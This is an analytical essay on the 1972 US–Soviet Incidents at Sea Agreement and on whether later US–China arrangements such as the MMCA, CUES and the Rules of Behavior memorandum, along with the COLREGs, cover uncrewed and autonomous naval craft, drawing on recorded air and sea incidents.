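# The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a Model for US–China Encounters with Uncrewed Craft

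## The US–Soviet agreement and why it worked

In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they met on or over the high seas. American officers and scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether the United States needs something similar with China. The question has become more pressing as navies range further from home, and *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, predicts more frequent encounters between them. Some analysts now want to extend the 1972 approach to uncrewed craft, meaning vessels and aircraft with nobody on board, whether steered remotely or by their own software. Whether rules that two crewed navies wrote for each other can govern such encounters between the United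 States and China depends largely on why the rules worked the first time, which is harder to establish than the agreement's reputation suggests.

In 1972 the "high seas" were all waters beyond a country's territorial sea, the narrow coastal belt that it governs much as it governs its land. The exclusive economic zone came later, in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It stretches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and gives the coastal state rights over the fish, oil and other resources there. The COLREGs are the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which bind both naval and civilian vessels. Rule 5, quoted by the international ports association IAPH in *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea*, obliges every vessel to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing" and by any other suitable means. A confidence-building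 measure is an agreed step, such as a rule of conduct or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of unintended conflict. INCSEA is a standard example. Such measures do not change the size or weaponry of each side's forces, as the Federation of American Scientists, a security research group, explains in its summary of the agreement.

### From harassment to the Moscow summit

For two decades after the Second World War, most incidents between the two navies happened close to the Soviet coast. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began to send ships to every ocean. David Winkler, a naval historian and former US Navy officer, describes what followed in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, shone searchlights at them and manoeuvred dangerously around ships that were launching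 aircraft or taking on supplies. The Americans responded in kind. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called it a "running game of chicken" and admitted that "it took two to play". Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, complained that American jets were buzzing Soviet cargo ships.

On 10 May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker, part of a submarine-hunting group in the Sea of Japan, collided with a Soviet destroyer, and the next day a second Soviet destroyer hit it. The collisions brought dangerous encounters between the two navies to the American public's attention. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that Washington consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. President Johnson's administration instead offered Moscow discussions on "safety on the sea" on 16 April 1968 (the Federation of American Scientists dates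 the offer to March). Five weeks later a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes over the carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. Moscow still did not take up the offer. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) dates the Walker collisions a year too late, placing them two weeks before the bomber crash. The *New York Times* reported the second collision on 12 May 1967.

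The Soviets answered in November 1970, and Winkler has examined why. One clue is what a senior Soviet captain told an American delegate privately at a reception in Leningrad during the first round of talks. The Soviet fleet had grown so fast, he said, that officers in their early thirties were commanding new missile ships, and some of them lacked maturity and shiphandling skill. Neither side wanted a careless captain to start a war. Winkler adds other motives. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from two million tons of capacity at the end of the war to more than thirteen million, and Western navies could threaten it. A direct relationship with the US Navy would also raise the Soviet Navy's standing at home, where it had long ranked last among the armed services.

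According to William D. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiations took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs were discussing practical matters out of the political limelight. The first session was in Moscow in October 1971 and the second in Washington the following May. Politics also helped. During the Moscow session, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit the Soviet Union in May 1972. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, immediately saw why the visit mattered: "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". Gorshkov and John Warner, the Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement for their governments in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

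### What the two navies agreed

Most of the text is seamanship. Denitsa Raynova of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, quotes its main phrases in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (2016), and Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists go through it provision by provision. On and over the high seas, the parties agreed that:

- ships would remain "well clear" of each other, would not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations, and would give room to any ship launching aircraft or replenishing;
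- formations would not manoeuvre in busy shipping lanes that have an internationally recognised traffic scheme;
- a ship watching another would keep far enough off to avoid a collision, and would not "embarrass" it (in the sailor's sense of hampering it) or endanger it;
- nobody would simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, launch objects towards a passing ship, or light up its bridge;
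- aircraft commanders would approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution, and would not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them;
- ships in sight of each other would use agreed signals, including a warning when submarines were exercising below;
- each side would give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft.

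Two further provisions cover what happens after an incident. Each navy reports incidents to the other through its naval attaché, the officer posted to its embassy in the other capital, so that complaints do not have to go through the foreign ministries. Delegations also meet annually to review the past year.

The agreement had gaps. Smith writes that, at American insistence, it has no rules for submarines meeting submarines. Governments adopted the present COLREGs only in October 1972, and they took effect in 1977, so the agreement's references to the "Rules of the Road" first meant an earlier edition. The parties also relied on the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which described a warship as "manned by a crew who are under regular naval discipline", as printed in East Germany's official gazette, *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1974 Seite 470* (1974). Nobody in 1972 had reason to think that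 requiring a crew would exclude anything important.

The hardest argument was over the Soviet proposal to fix distances within which neither side's ships and aircraft could approach the other's. Winkler gives two reasons why the Americans refused. Fixed distances would have hampered intelligence collection, where American naval intelligence thought the Soviets already had the advantage because US ships opened themselves to visitors in hundreds of foreign ports and Soviet ships did not. They might also have set a bad precedent for the law-of-the-sea negotiations then under way. The parties settled on general standards of conduct, with the understanding that the Soviets could raise the matter again, which they did at later reviews. American participants told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been benign.

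The American case against fixed distances may have been wrong, or at least may no longer hold. Richard Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, argued in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that fixed distances for aircraft deserve another look. Radar and satellite positioning make distances easy to measure, and modern sensors let ships and aircraft watch each other from farther away. A fixed distance would also help a captain whose orders oblige the ship to defend itself against "demonstrated hostile intent" and who has seconds to decide whether a low pass by an attack aircraft counts. The general standard leaves that judgement to the officer on the bridge, who has to work out what "well clear" means for a particular ship and sea conditions. It is reasonable to expect this of an experienced officer, but much less clear what the standard would mean for a vessel with no officer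 on board.

The first annual review, in Washington in May 1973, led to a protocol in which each side pledged that its forces would not make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. This was narrower than Moss's description of the protocol as extending the agreement's provisions to those ships. It did not regulate how merchant or fishing crews behaved towards warships. The size of the Soviet merchant fleet and Gorshkov's complaints about low-flying jets help explain why Moscow valued the protocol.

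### Explanations for its success

Many accounts of INCSEA's success start with a shared interest in open seas. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who teaches international law, argues that the agreement worked because both superpowers had global navies and wanted the right to sail them anywhere. They "routinely teamed up" to defend navigation rights when governments drafted the Law of the Sea convention. On this view, the agreement was easy to keep because neither side was trying to drive the other out of international waters, and they disagreed only about how to behave there.

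Pedrozo also stresses that the fleets were comparable. The Soviets had the world's largest submarine force and twenty-five cruisers to the Americans' nine, and their Okean exercise of 1970 involved more than 200 ships. But Steve Kime, a former naval attaché in Moscow, told Winkler that the Soviet Navy was credible as a nuclear threat and as a presence but not yet in a conventional war, and that the agreement forced the Americans to treat it as an equal "even though in reality they were not". If Kime is right, the Soviets gained parity partly through the agreement, and their wish to keep it explains much of their later conduct. This would weaken the argument that two navies must be equals before such an agreement can work.

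Winkler puts more weight on how the two navies dealt with each other. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side at the first review, told his delegation to forget about collecting secrets and to accept "that the Russians could be right". The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way to Washington. When the Soviet leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it, though he could not later explain why he said this. According to Winkler (2016) in *Trust Began with a Lie*, Alekseyev took the joke for candour and went about praising Weinel's honesty.

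Privacy allowed the two navies to speak frankly at the reviews. Winkler wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that the US Navy kept a rubber stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers going to the reviews. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and saying that the pilot would be punished. Schoette called this unheard of in the history of arms control talks. An admiral would probably not have said this in front of reporters, and Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would make such an admission today.

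The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones had made a similar case much earlier, in a 1985 article, "A Quiet Success for Arms Control". Lynn-Jones attributed the agreement's success to both navies' interest in avoiding accidents and to a channel in which officers could settle complaints as professionals and without publicity. By the time Lynn-Jones wrote a chapter on applying and extending the agreement for SIPRI's *Security at Sea* (1990), Britain and West Germany had signed their own versions with Moscow.

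The meetings also continued when relations were bad, which advocates of the model admire most. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then claim a breach and demand a renegotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went, as Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), but declined the more lavish entertainment. Its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1985, after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany, Washington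 postponed the review by six months but still held it.

### How good is the evidence?

The best-known claim about the agreement's results is that the number of incidents had fallen from one hundred a year to forty two years after it took effect. Pedrozo reports this despite opposing a US–China version, but cites only a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral who was arguing for an agreement with China. Pedrozo's article cites no count by either navy and does not explain what qualified as an incident. Charles Bogart, in a review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, says that Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters in a history that runs from 1945 to 2016. At a hundred a year, three years in the 1960s would have produced more incidents than that. The figure of one hundred must therefore either include many minor encounters that Winkler left out or be a round-number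 guess.

The decline in incidents is much better supported. Winkler finds that they dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade. In 1985 Secretary of the Navy John Lehman, who was no enthusiast for détente, said that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

But a fall in incidents after 1972 does not show that the agreement caused it. The same Moscow summit produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first limits on strategic missiles. The Vietnam War, which Moss lists among the reasons the two fleets had been so close together, was ending for the United States. Any of this could have reduced incidents, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the better relations that made them possible. Separating the two would require evidence from a period when relations worsened but the rules stayed in place.

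During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviets almost doubled their Mediterranean squadron, according to a paper in the Italian conference volume *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo* (1996), and nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo notes that no serious incident followed, "thanks in part to INCSEA". "In part" seems fair, because two fleets that close to war had other strong reasons to be careful, and the absence of a serious incident is weak evidence for any particular cause.

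The events of 1983 are more persuasive because they show the agreement in use. On 1 September the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet, west of Sakhalin Island, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested in the way the agreement prescribes. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "cut it out" and reported that the Soviets did. At the next review, the Soviets went out of their way to repair the damage. Lehman described smaller cases on both sides. When the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, it would stop, and the Americans changed the way their fighters joined up on Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. These responses would have been unlikely if the agreement had merely been a by-product of good relations, because relations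 in 1983 were about as bad as they ever got.

Later experience with Russia is less encouraging. The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records a review in Moscow that July. But after Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014, Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over American destroyers, including USS Donald Cook in April 2016, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. The flybys continued even though the annual talks did too. In 2016 Winkler regarded such incidents as rare hiccups in a 44-year record, which may be right. Still, they suggest that the rules restrain pilots only as far as their government wants them restrained.

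Another limit of INCSEA was that it covered only the high seas, so it did not settle how either side should behave in the part of the Black Sea where their ships collided in 1988. On 12 February two Soviet frigates deliberately pushed against USS Caron and USS Yorktown to force them off course. The American ships had entered the territorial sea that Moscow claimed off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets a foreign ship cross such waters if it does nothing harmful there. Moscow held that warships needed permission. INCSEA's review meeting that summer was still useful. When a Soviet admiral complained there that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative", the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. McKinney (2019), in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, reads the settlement at Jackson Hole, Wyoming,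 in September 1989 as a bargain in which the Soviets publicly acknowledged that warships have the right of passage and the Americans tacitly stopped making a show of using it. Pedrozo cites the same settlement as proof that the two governments wanted the same law all along. McKinney's reading fits the sequence better, since ships had collided before Moscow changed its position. On either reading, resolving the dispute over access took a separate legal agreement.

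Yuan Zhang, a historian of international relations at Wuhan University, doubts the success story more thoroughly. In a talk abstract in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, Zhang uses American records of the negotiations to argue that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In Zhang's view, the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation". White House papers support the first of these claims. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a memo of 4 November 1971, Sonnenfeldt reported that the Soviets would expect some American concession on encounters between aircraft. He recommended a study to ensure that the American position in a second round would protect "our operational and intelligence interests". A week later, in *National Security Study Memorandum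 140*, Kissinger (1971) ordered the study, with particular attention to American aircraft operating near Soviet aircraft and ships. The refusal of fixed distances and the agreement's silence on submarines also suggest that Washington kept the surveillance it wanted while giving up dangerous habits it didn't need.

The second half of Zhang's argument is a weaker objection than it sounds. The navies kept shadowing each other for the rest of the Cold War, but the negotiators had promised only to prevent collisions, and it was much better for ships to follow each other at a safe distance than to collide.

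Nobody has established how any of this looked from Moscow. McKinney's main complaint about Winkler's history is that it uses virtually no Russian sources, although Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American participant. The standard account of Soviet motives is therefore based mostly on American officers' recollections of what Soviet officers told them, often at receptions. McKinney asks whether Soviet commanders used incidents as deliberate signals of resolve. If they did, the rules worked because Moscow had decided it no longer needed to send that signal or had found another way to send it.

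## What the US–China agreements say, and where they leave out uncrewed craft

The United States and China have no INCSEA of their own. Between 1998 and 2015 they agreed three texts that together reproduce much of it: the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which set up regular talks; the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which they share with other Pacific navies; and a memorandum between their defence ministries on rules of behaviour. Only the MMCA appears to be legally binding, and it contains no rules for handling ships or aircraft.

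### Rebuilding INCSEA in pieces

William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, and Chi Haotian, the Chinese defence minister, signed the MMCA in January 1998. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* gives its full title as an agreement on "Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety". The American delegation avoided the words "incidents at sea", most likely because they recalled an agreement between Cold War adversaries and Washington did not want to describe China as an adversary.

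Pedrozo cites the MMCA by its number in the State Department's treaty series, which suggests that Washington regards it as binding, but it commits the two sides only to consult. Like INCSEA, it has review meetings, where delegates go over the past year's unsafe incidents, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. It left out INCSEA's rules of manoeuvre and signals, so it gave a captain facing a Chinese warship no procedures to follow. After a standoff in March 2009 between Chinese ships and the American surveillance ship Impeccable, *Incidents at Sea* called the MMCA "evidently inadequate". Pedrozo reports, however, that the head of the US Navy thought the COLREGs were enough.

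The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) supplied the signals. New Zealand first proposed such a code in 1994, according to *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014). The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular gathering of the region's navies, endorsed CUES at Qingdao on 22 April 2014, with the support of both the American and Chinese navies. Zhou, an honorary fellow at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, writes that the 21 members voted unanimously, but U.S. Pacific Fleet reported only "an overwhelming majority".

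The English text appears in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), an unofficial Japanese–English transcription. Radio is the preferred method of communication, and English is the default language. Ships call each other on channel 16, and ships and aircraft call each other on set frequencies. The code explains how to address the other party when its call sign is unknown, and how to send a manoeuvring signal such as "TURN PORT 270" so that the receiving ship has time to decode it. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* describes a draft obtained by Reuters that also included flares in three colours and a list of English terms. The code allows captains to tell each other their position and intentions but does not require them to.

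Zhou notes that many of CUES's articles resemble INCSEA's, and the list of provocations, from aiming weapons to aerobatics, is nearly the same. CUES adds fire-control radar, which directs a ship's weapons onto a target, and harmful use of lasers. But INCSEA prohibits such acts, whereas CUES lists them as things "the prudent commander might generally avoid". CUES also drops INCSEA's rule for ships watching other ships, its protection for ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies, and the annual review. The symposium declines to arbitrate disputes, and navies adopt the code voluntarily.

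CUES is also limited by its title to "unplanned" encounters, in which the two sides meet "casually or unexpectedly". Zhou complains that American ships, aircraft and drones come to China's exclusive economic zone all year round for reconnaissance. These missions are deliberate, and so are the fighter flights sent to intercept them, so on a strict reading CUES does not cover the encounters that worry both governments most.

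The Rules of Behavior memorandum has no such restriction in its title. Presidents Obama and Xi discussed the idea in June 2013, and James Foggo, then a US rear admiral, led the American side in the talks that followed. Foggo (2023) recalls that the talks began slowly because the two sides disagreed over whether to use "rules" or "standards" in the title. The Chinese negotiator, Rear Admiral Li Ji, broke the deadlock by saying that the two presidents, not the men on a ship's bridge or in a cockpit, should decide whether to go to war. The Soviet captain in Leningrad had given much the same reason in 1971. The two defence chiefs signed the memorandum in November 2014.

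The preamble, printed in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), cites the COLREGs, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the MMCA and CUES. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the memorandum restates existing rules and creates no new ones. Officials signed the annex on encounters between aircraft in Beijing on 15 September 2015 and in Washington three days later, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015).

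Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, summarised the air annex in a passage quoted by the Philippine journalist Ellen Tordesillas. Under the annex, pilots should identify themselves, state their intentions and speak English. A "prudent pilot" does not approach another aircraft at an uncontrolled rate or interfere with the launch and recovery of aircraft from a ship, which restores part of what CUES had dropped. The commander who starts an interception must keep a safe separation, and the intercepted aircraft must not manoeuvre recklessly. Like INCSEA, the annex specifies no distance. Glaser thought this sensible but noted that it leaves split-second decisions to Chinese fighter pilots who often lack experience.

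Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much the annex added. Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute carried in 2016, point out that the annex is not legally binding and argue that it creates no new norms, because customary law already requires military aircraft to show due regard for others. Glaser believed that it did something new by setting rules between the military aircraft of different countries. Kraska and Pedrozo are right about the law, but "due regard" does not specify what each pilot has to do in an encounter. The annex begins to specify this, and pilots can use it even though it is not legally binding.

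### Craft outside the definitions

Article I of INCSEA leaves out uncrewed aircraft because it defines "aircraft" as military "manned" craft, heavier or lighter than air, excluding spacecraft. It requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, the same test as in the *Convention on the High Seas* (1958). The four agreements and the COLREGs compare as follows.

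| Text | Legal status | Ships | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA (1972) | Binding | Warships "manned by a crew"; naval auxiliaries | "Manned" military craft only |
| MMCA (1998) | Binding, but only to consult | Refers generally to "maritime and air forces" | As for ships |
| CUES (2014) | Voluntary | "Warships, naval auxiliaries, and submarines" | Includes "unmanned aerial system or vehicles" |
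| Rules of Behavior memorandum (2014, 2015) | Non-binding | Naval vessels of the two sides | Military aircraft, with duties for pilots and aircrew |
| COLREGs (1972) | Binding | Any craft usable for transport on water | Seaplanes, when on the water |

INCSEA is therefore a poor model for rules on aerial drones. It requires aircraft commanders to use caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft, but its definitions of those terms exclude drones. If the United States and China copied the 1972 definitions, their agreement would cover fewer aircraft than CUES already does.

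*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, correctly notes that CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft. But they appear only in a single phrase in a definition, and nothing later in the code covers how a drone should behave or how a crewed ship should treat one. Shugart expects the existing agreements would need updating before they could deal with fully autonomous aircraft.

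For vessels on the surface, CNAS concludes that the two countries need new agreements or amendments. That may be too pessimistic about CUES. The code leaves the definition of "warship" to international law, which requires a crew. But a vessel that is not a warship still counts as a naval auxiliary if the armed forces own it or have "exclusive control" of it and use it for non-commercial government work. This definition doesn't mention a crew, so a US Navy drone boat fits the wording, even if nobody had one in mind in 2014. INCSEA defines auxiliaries more narrowly, requiring that they have the right to fly a naval auxiliary flag.

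One could also argue that operators ashore are the crew, because the traditional definition does not say that the crew must be on board. This argument is fairly convincing for a boat that an officer steers by remote control, but much less so for one that its own software steers for weeks at a time. Underwater drones are even harder to fit into the agreements, because CUES includes submarines without defining them and INCSEA has no rules for encounters between submarines.

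### Duties written for people

Even if a definition covers drones, the rules may not work for them. The Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, quoted in The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015), described the air annex as rules of behaviour "for the pilots". One rule, according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*, is that aircrew should refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", and the part about gestures has no application to an aircraft with no one aboard.

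Radio is a more serious problem because CUES relies on somebody answering. With a remotely piloted aircraft, an operator hundreds of miles away can reply if the craft relays the call and the link is working. If software is flying it, there may be nobody to reply. The code says aircraft should follow its communication procedures "to the extent that they are able", which excuses a silent drone but doesn't help the captain trying to reach it. The captain also cannot tell which kind of drone it is. CNAS lists remote or autonomous control among the things the other side cannot readily verify.

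Older incident agreements had a fallback for aircraft that could not communicate by radio. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) lists a provision under which such aircraft use visual signals instead. This assumes that someone aboard is watching for the signals, or at least that the aircraft has a camera and software that can recognise them.

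Other duties depend on judgement. Under CUES, commanders should consider whether the other side could misinterpret an action before they take it. They should work out a safe distance from seven factors, including the crew's training and their understanding of the other vessel's intentions. Engineers can program a minimum distance into a drone boat, but neither CUES nor INCSEA supplies one. The United States refused fixed distances in 1972, which made sense for experienced officers but leaves the designers of uncrewed craft without a number that both navies accept.

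The code's advice on electronic interference also assumes a crew. CUES says interference with command and control systems may be a safety hazard, and the affected ship should find the source and ask those responsible to stop. Officers on a crewed ship can keep steering while they do this, but on a remotely controlled boat the interference may cut off the steering.

### What the COLREGs still require

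The COLREGs matter more for uncrewed vessels than any of the naval texts because they are binding and do not depend on what counts as a warship. They cover every description of water craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", as quoted in Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. The 2014 memorandum acknowledges that the rules apply to all vessels flagged by the two countries, "including naval ships". The definition may not cover a small drone that carries sensors and could hardly transport anything else, but a boat-sized drone is much harder to exclude.

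The rules make no exception for a vessel without a crew. It must keep a look-out, travel at a safe speed, judge the risk of collision, act early to avoid one, and show the right lights. Having no crew does not give it priority. Other vessels must keep clear of one that is "not under command", but that term covers only a vessel that something exceptional has left unable to manoeuvre. A drone boat in working order does not qualify, but one that has lost its control link might, and it would then have to show two red lights at night or two black shapes by day. CUES tells a disabled ship to "hoist two black balls", which an uncrewed craft would have to do automatically.

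The look-out rule is the hardest to apply to uncrewed craft because it requires watching "by sight and hearing" and does not specify whether those must be human senses. If they must, a fully autonomous vessel breaks the rule whenever it sails. But if the purpose is to detect other vessels in time, cameras and microphones with an attentive operator should satisfy it, and perhaps good software alone.

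The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has begun addressing such questions for merchant ships. CNAS reported in 2024 that the agency planned voluntary guidance for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but both dates have slipped. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the committee expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. Work on a trial phase was due to begin in December 2026.

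The code covers remotely controlled and autonomous ships, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that it applies even when there are people on board. Each ship must have a master, who can be ashore but keeps overall responsibility. This principle would be useful to navies because it gives the other side a person to hold responsible. But the code applies only to cargo ships under the main convention on safety at sea, which excludes warships, so it does not bind either navy. Navies would also have to wait until 2032 to use it as an example.

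### Craft that no navy owns

CNAS gives the example of Saildrone, a company whose uncrewed vessels have worked under contract for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf region. Whether CUES covers such a vessel depends on whether the contract gives the navy "exclusive control" of it, and the other side's captain has not seen that contract. CNAS doubts that an observer could reliably tell a state-run drone from one that a company operates for a state, or even identify which country controls a drone.

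INCSEA gave non-military craft more protection than its successors do. Its 1973 protocol bans simulated attacks on non-military ships, which could protect a contractor's drone. CUES, an arrangement between navies about naval ships and aircraft, has no equivalent protection.

The same restriction leaves civilian law enforcement vessels and aircraft outside CUES, although they are involved in most incidents in the East and South China Seas, according to *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*. Obama and Xi committed themselves in 2015 to developing norms for coast guards as well, but none had appeared six years later. A drone boat launched from a coast guard cutter would still be covered by the COLREGs, but not by the agreed list of provocations to avoid.

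## How the agreements have fared, and whether US–China conditions differ

Dangerous encounters between American and Chinese crews began soon after the two countries signed the MMCA and have continued through every later agreement. Some of the danger comes from mistakes, which better rules can make rarer, and some comes from Chinese crews trying to make American ones leave. A rule against trying to force crews out helps only if the Chinese government wants to follow it. Much of the argument over copying INCSEA is about which cause accounts for more of the danger.

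### Collisions and near-collisions since 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot ejected and was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the crew for eleven days. The collision was presumably an accident, but the close flying that led to it was deliberate. A week earlier, a Chinese frigate had ordered the American survey ship Bowditch out of China's exclusive economic zone.

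The MMCA was of some use after the collision. Redden and Saunders (2012) write in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study for the US National Defense University, that the collision stopped military contacts for more than a year. Yet Pedrozo, who was a legal adviser to MMCA investigations, records a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September and another in Beijing in December, so this channel apparently stayed open. Pedrozo also reports that Chinese pilots flew later intercepts much more safely. The two countries agreed no new rules for aircraft in those years, so the improvement must have had another cause, perhaps new orders or the shock of losing a pilot.

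Pressure on American ships continued, increasingly from vessels outside the Chinese navy. On 8 March 2009 three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships surrounded USNS Impeccable, which was towing a long cable of underwater microphones south of Hainan. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable and then stopped in front of the Impeccable, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of another American surveillance ship, USNS Victorious, whose crew drove them off with a water hose.

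On 5 December 2013 a Chinese naval vessel stopped in the path of the cruiser USS Cowpens, which was watching China's first aircraft carrier in the South China Sea. Chinese state media said the cruiser had entered a 45-kilometre defensive zone around the carrier. The United States does not recognise such zones on the high seas. The two sides disagreed about how close a watching ship may come, which INCSEA also left to captains' judgement.

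By 2018 CUES and the Rules of Behavior memorandum were both in place. On 30 September that year, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of USS Decatur near Gaven Reef, in the disputed Spratly Islands, and the American ship had to turn away. On 3 June 2023 another Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait. *China's air and maritime coercion*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, treats that crossing as part of a broader pattern of Chinese conduct. Both Chinese captains probably understood the rules, since passing so close ahead of another warship is bad seamanship under any of the texts, and they could have radioed the American ships.

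### What the Pentagon counted

At a Pentagon briefing on 17 October 2023, Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs, said that Chinese aircrews had carried out more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the whole previous decade. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos* (2023), published the same day, does not give the total but describes fifteen dated cases. In twelve of them, the fighter came within 75 feet of the American plane. One pilot fired eight flares from 900 feet away, and another flew a barrel roll around the American aircraft.

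Reporters at the briefing asked how many of the 180 were "unsafe and unprofessional", the military's usual label. Ratner would not say, because the criteria were classified. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, said only that "a subset" fit that label, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Sabrina Singh, Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary, Holds a Press Briefing* (2023). He added that the vast majority of intercepts around the world are safe.

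A count that one side compiles in this way is good evidence that particular events happened, especially when there is video. It is weaker evidence of a trend, because nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether officials applied the same criteria to the earlier decade. It provides very little evidence about fault, because the American list does not record what each plane was doing when the fighter arrived.

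The Pentagon also left out how often its aircraft fly there. The main public source for that is Chinese and has the opposite slant. Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026) reports that the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank that works from open-source data, counted about 1,200 missions by large reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025. If American aircraft flew about as often in 2021–23, the Pentagon's figure would mean a risky intercept on fewer than one flight in ten. This is only a rough estimate, because the two counts cover different years and areas. It suggests that most Chinese pilots kept a safe distance most of the time, and that the exceptions came from either individual recklessness or their commanders' decisions.

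### The talks, broken off and resumed

China's foreign ministry cancelled the MMCA meetings on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) also lists two other sets of military talks as cancelled, but cooperation on illegal migration and criminal cases as only suspended. A defence ministry spokesman, quoted by China Daily, called the measures a "necessary warning". Beijing stopped talks about safety for twenty months over a politician's visit, while Washington once delayed an INCSEA review by only six months over the killing of an American officer.

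The cancelled meetings do not explain the risky intercepts, however. The Pentagon says the intercepts began to increase in the autumn of 2021, and five of the fifteen cases it published happened before the meetings were cancelled.

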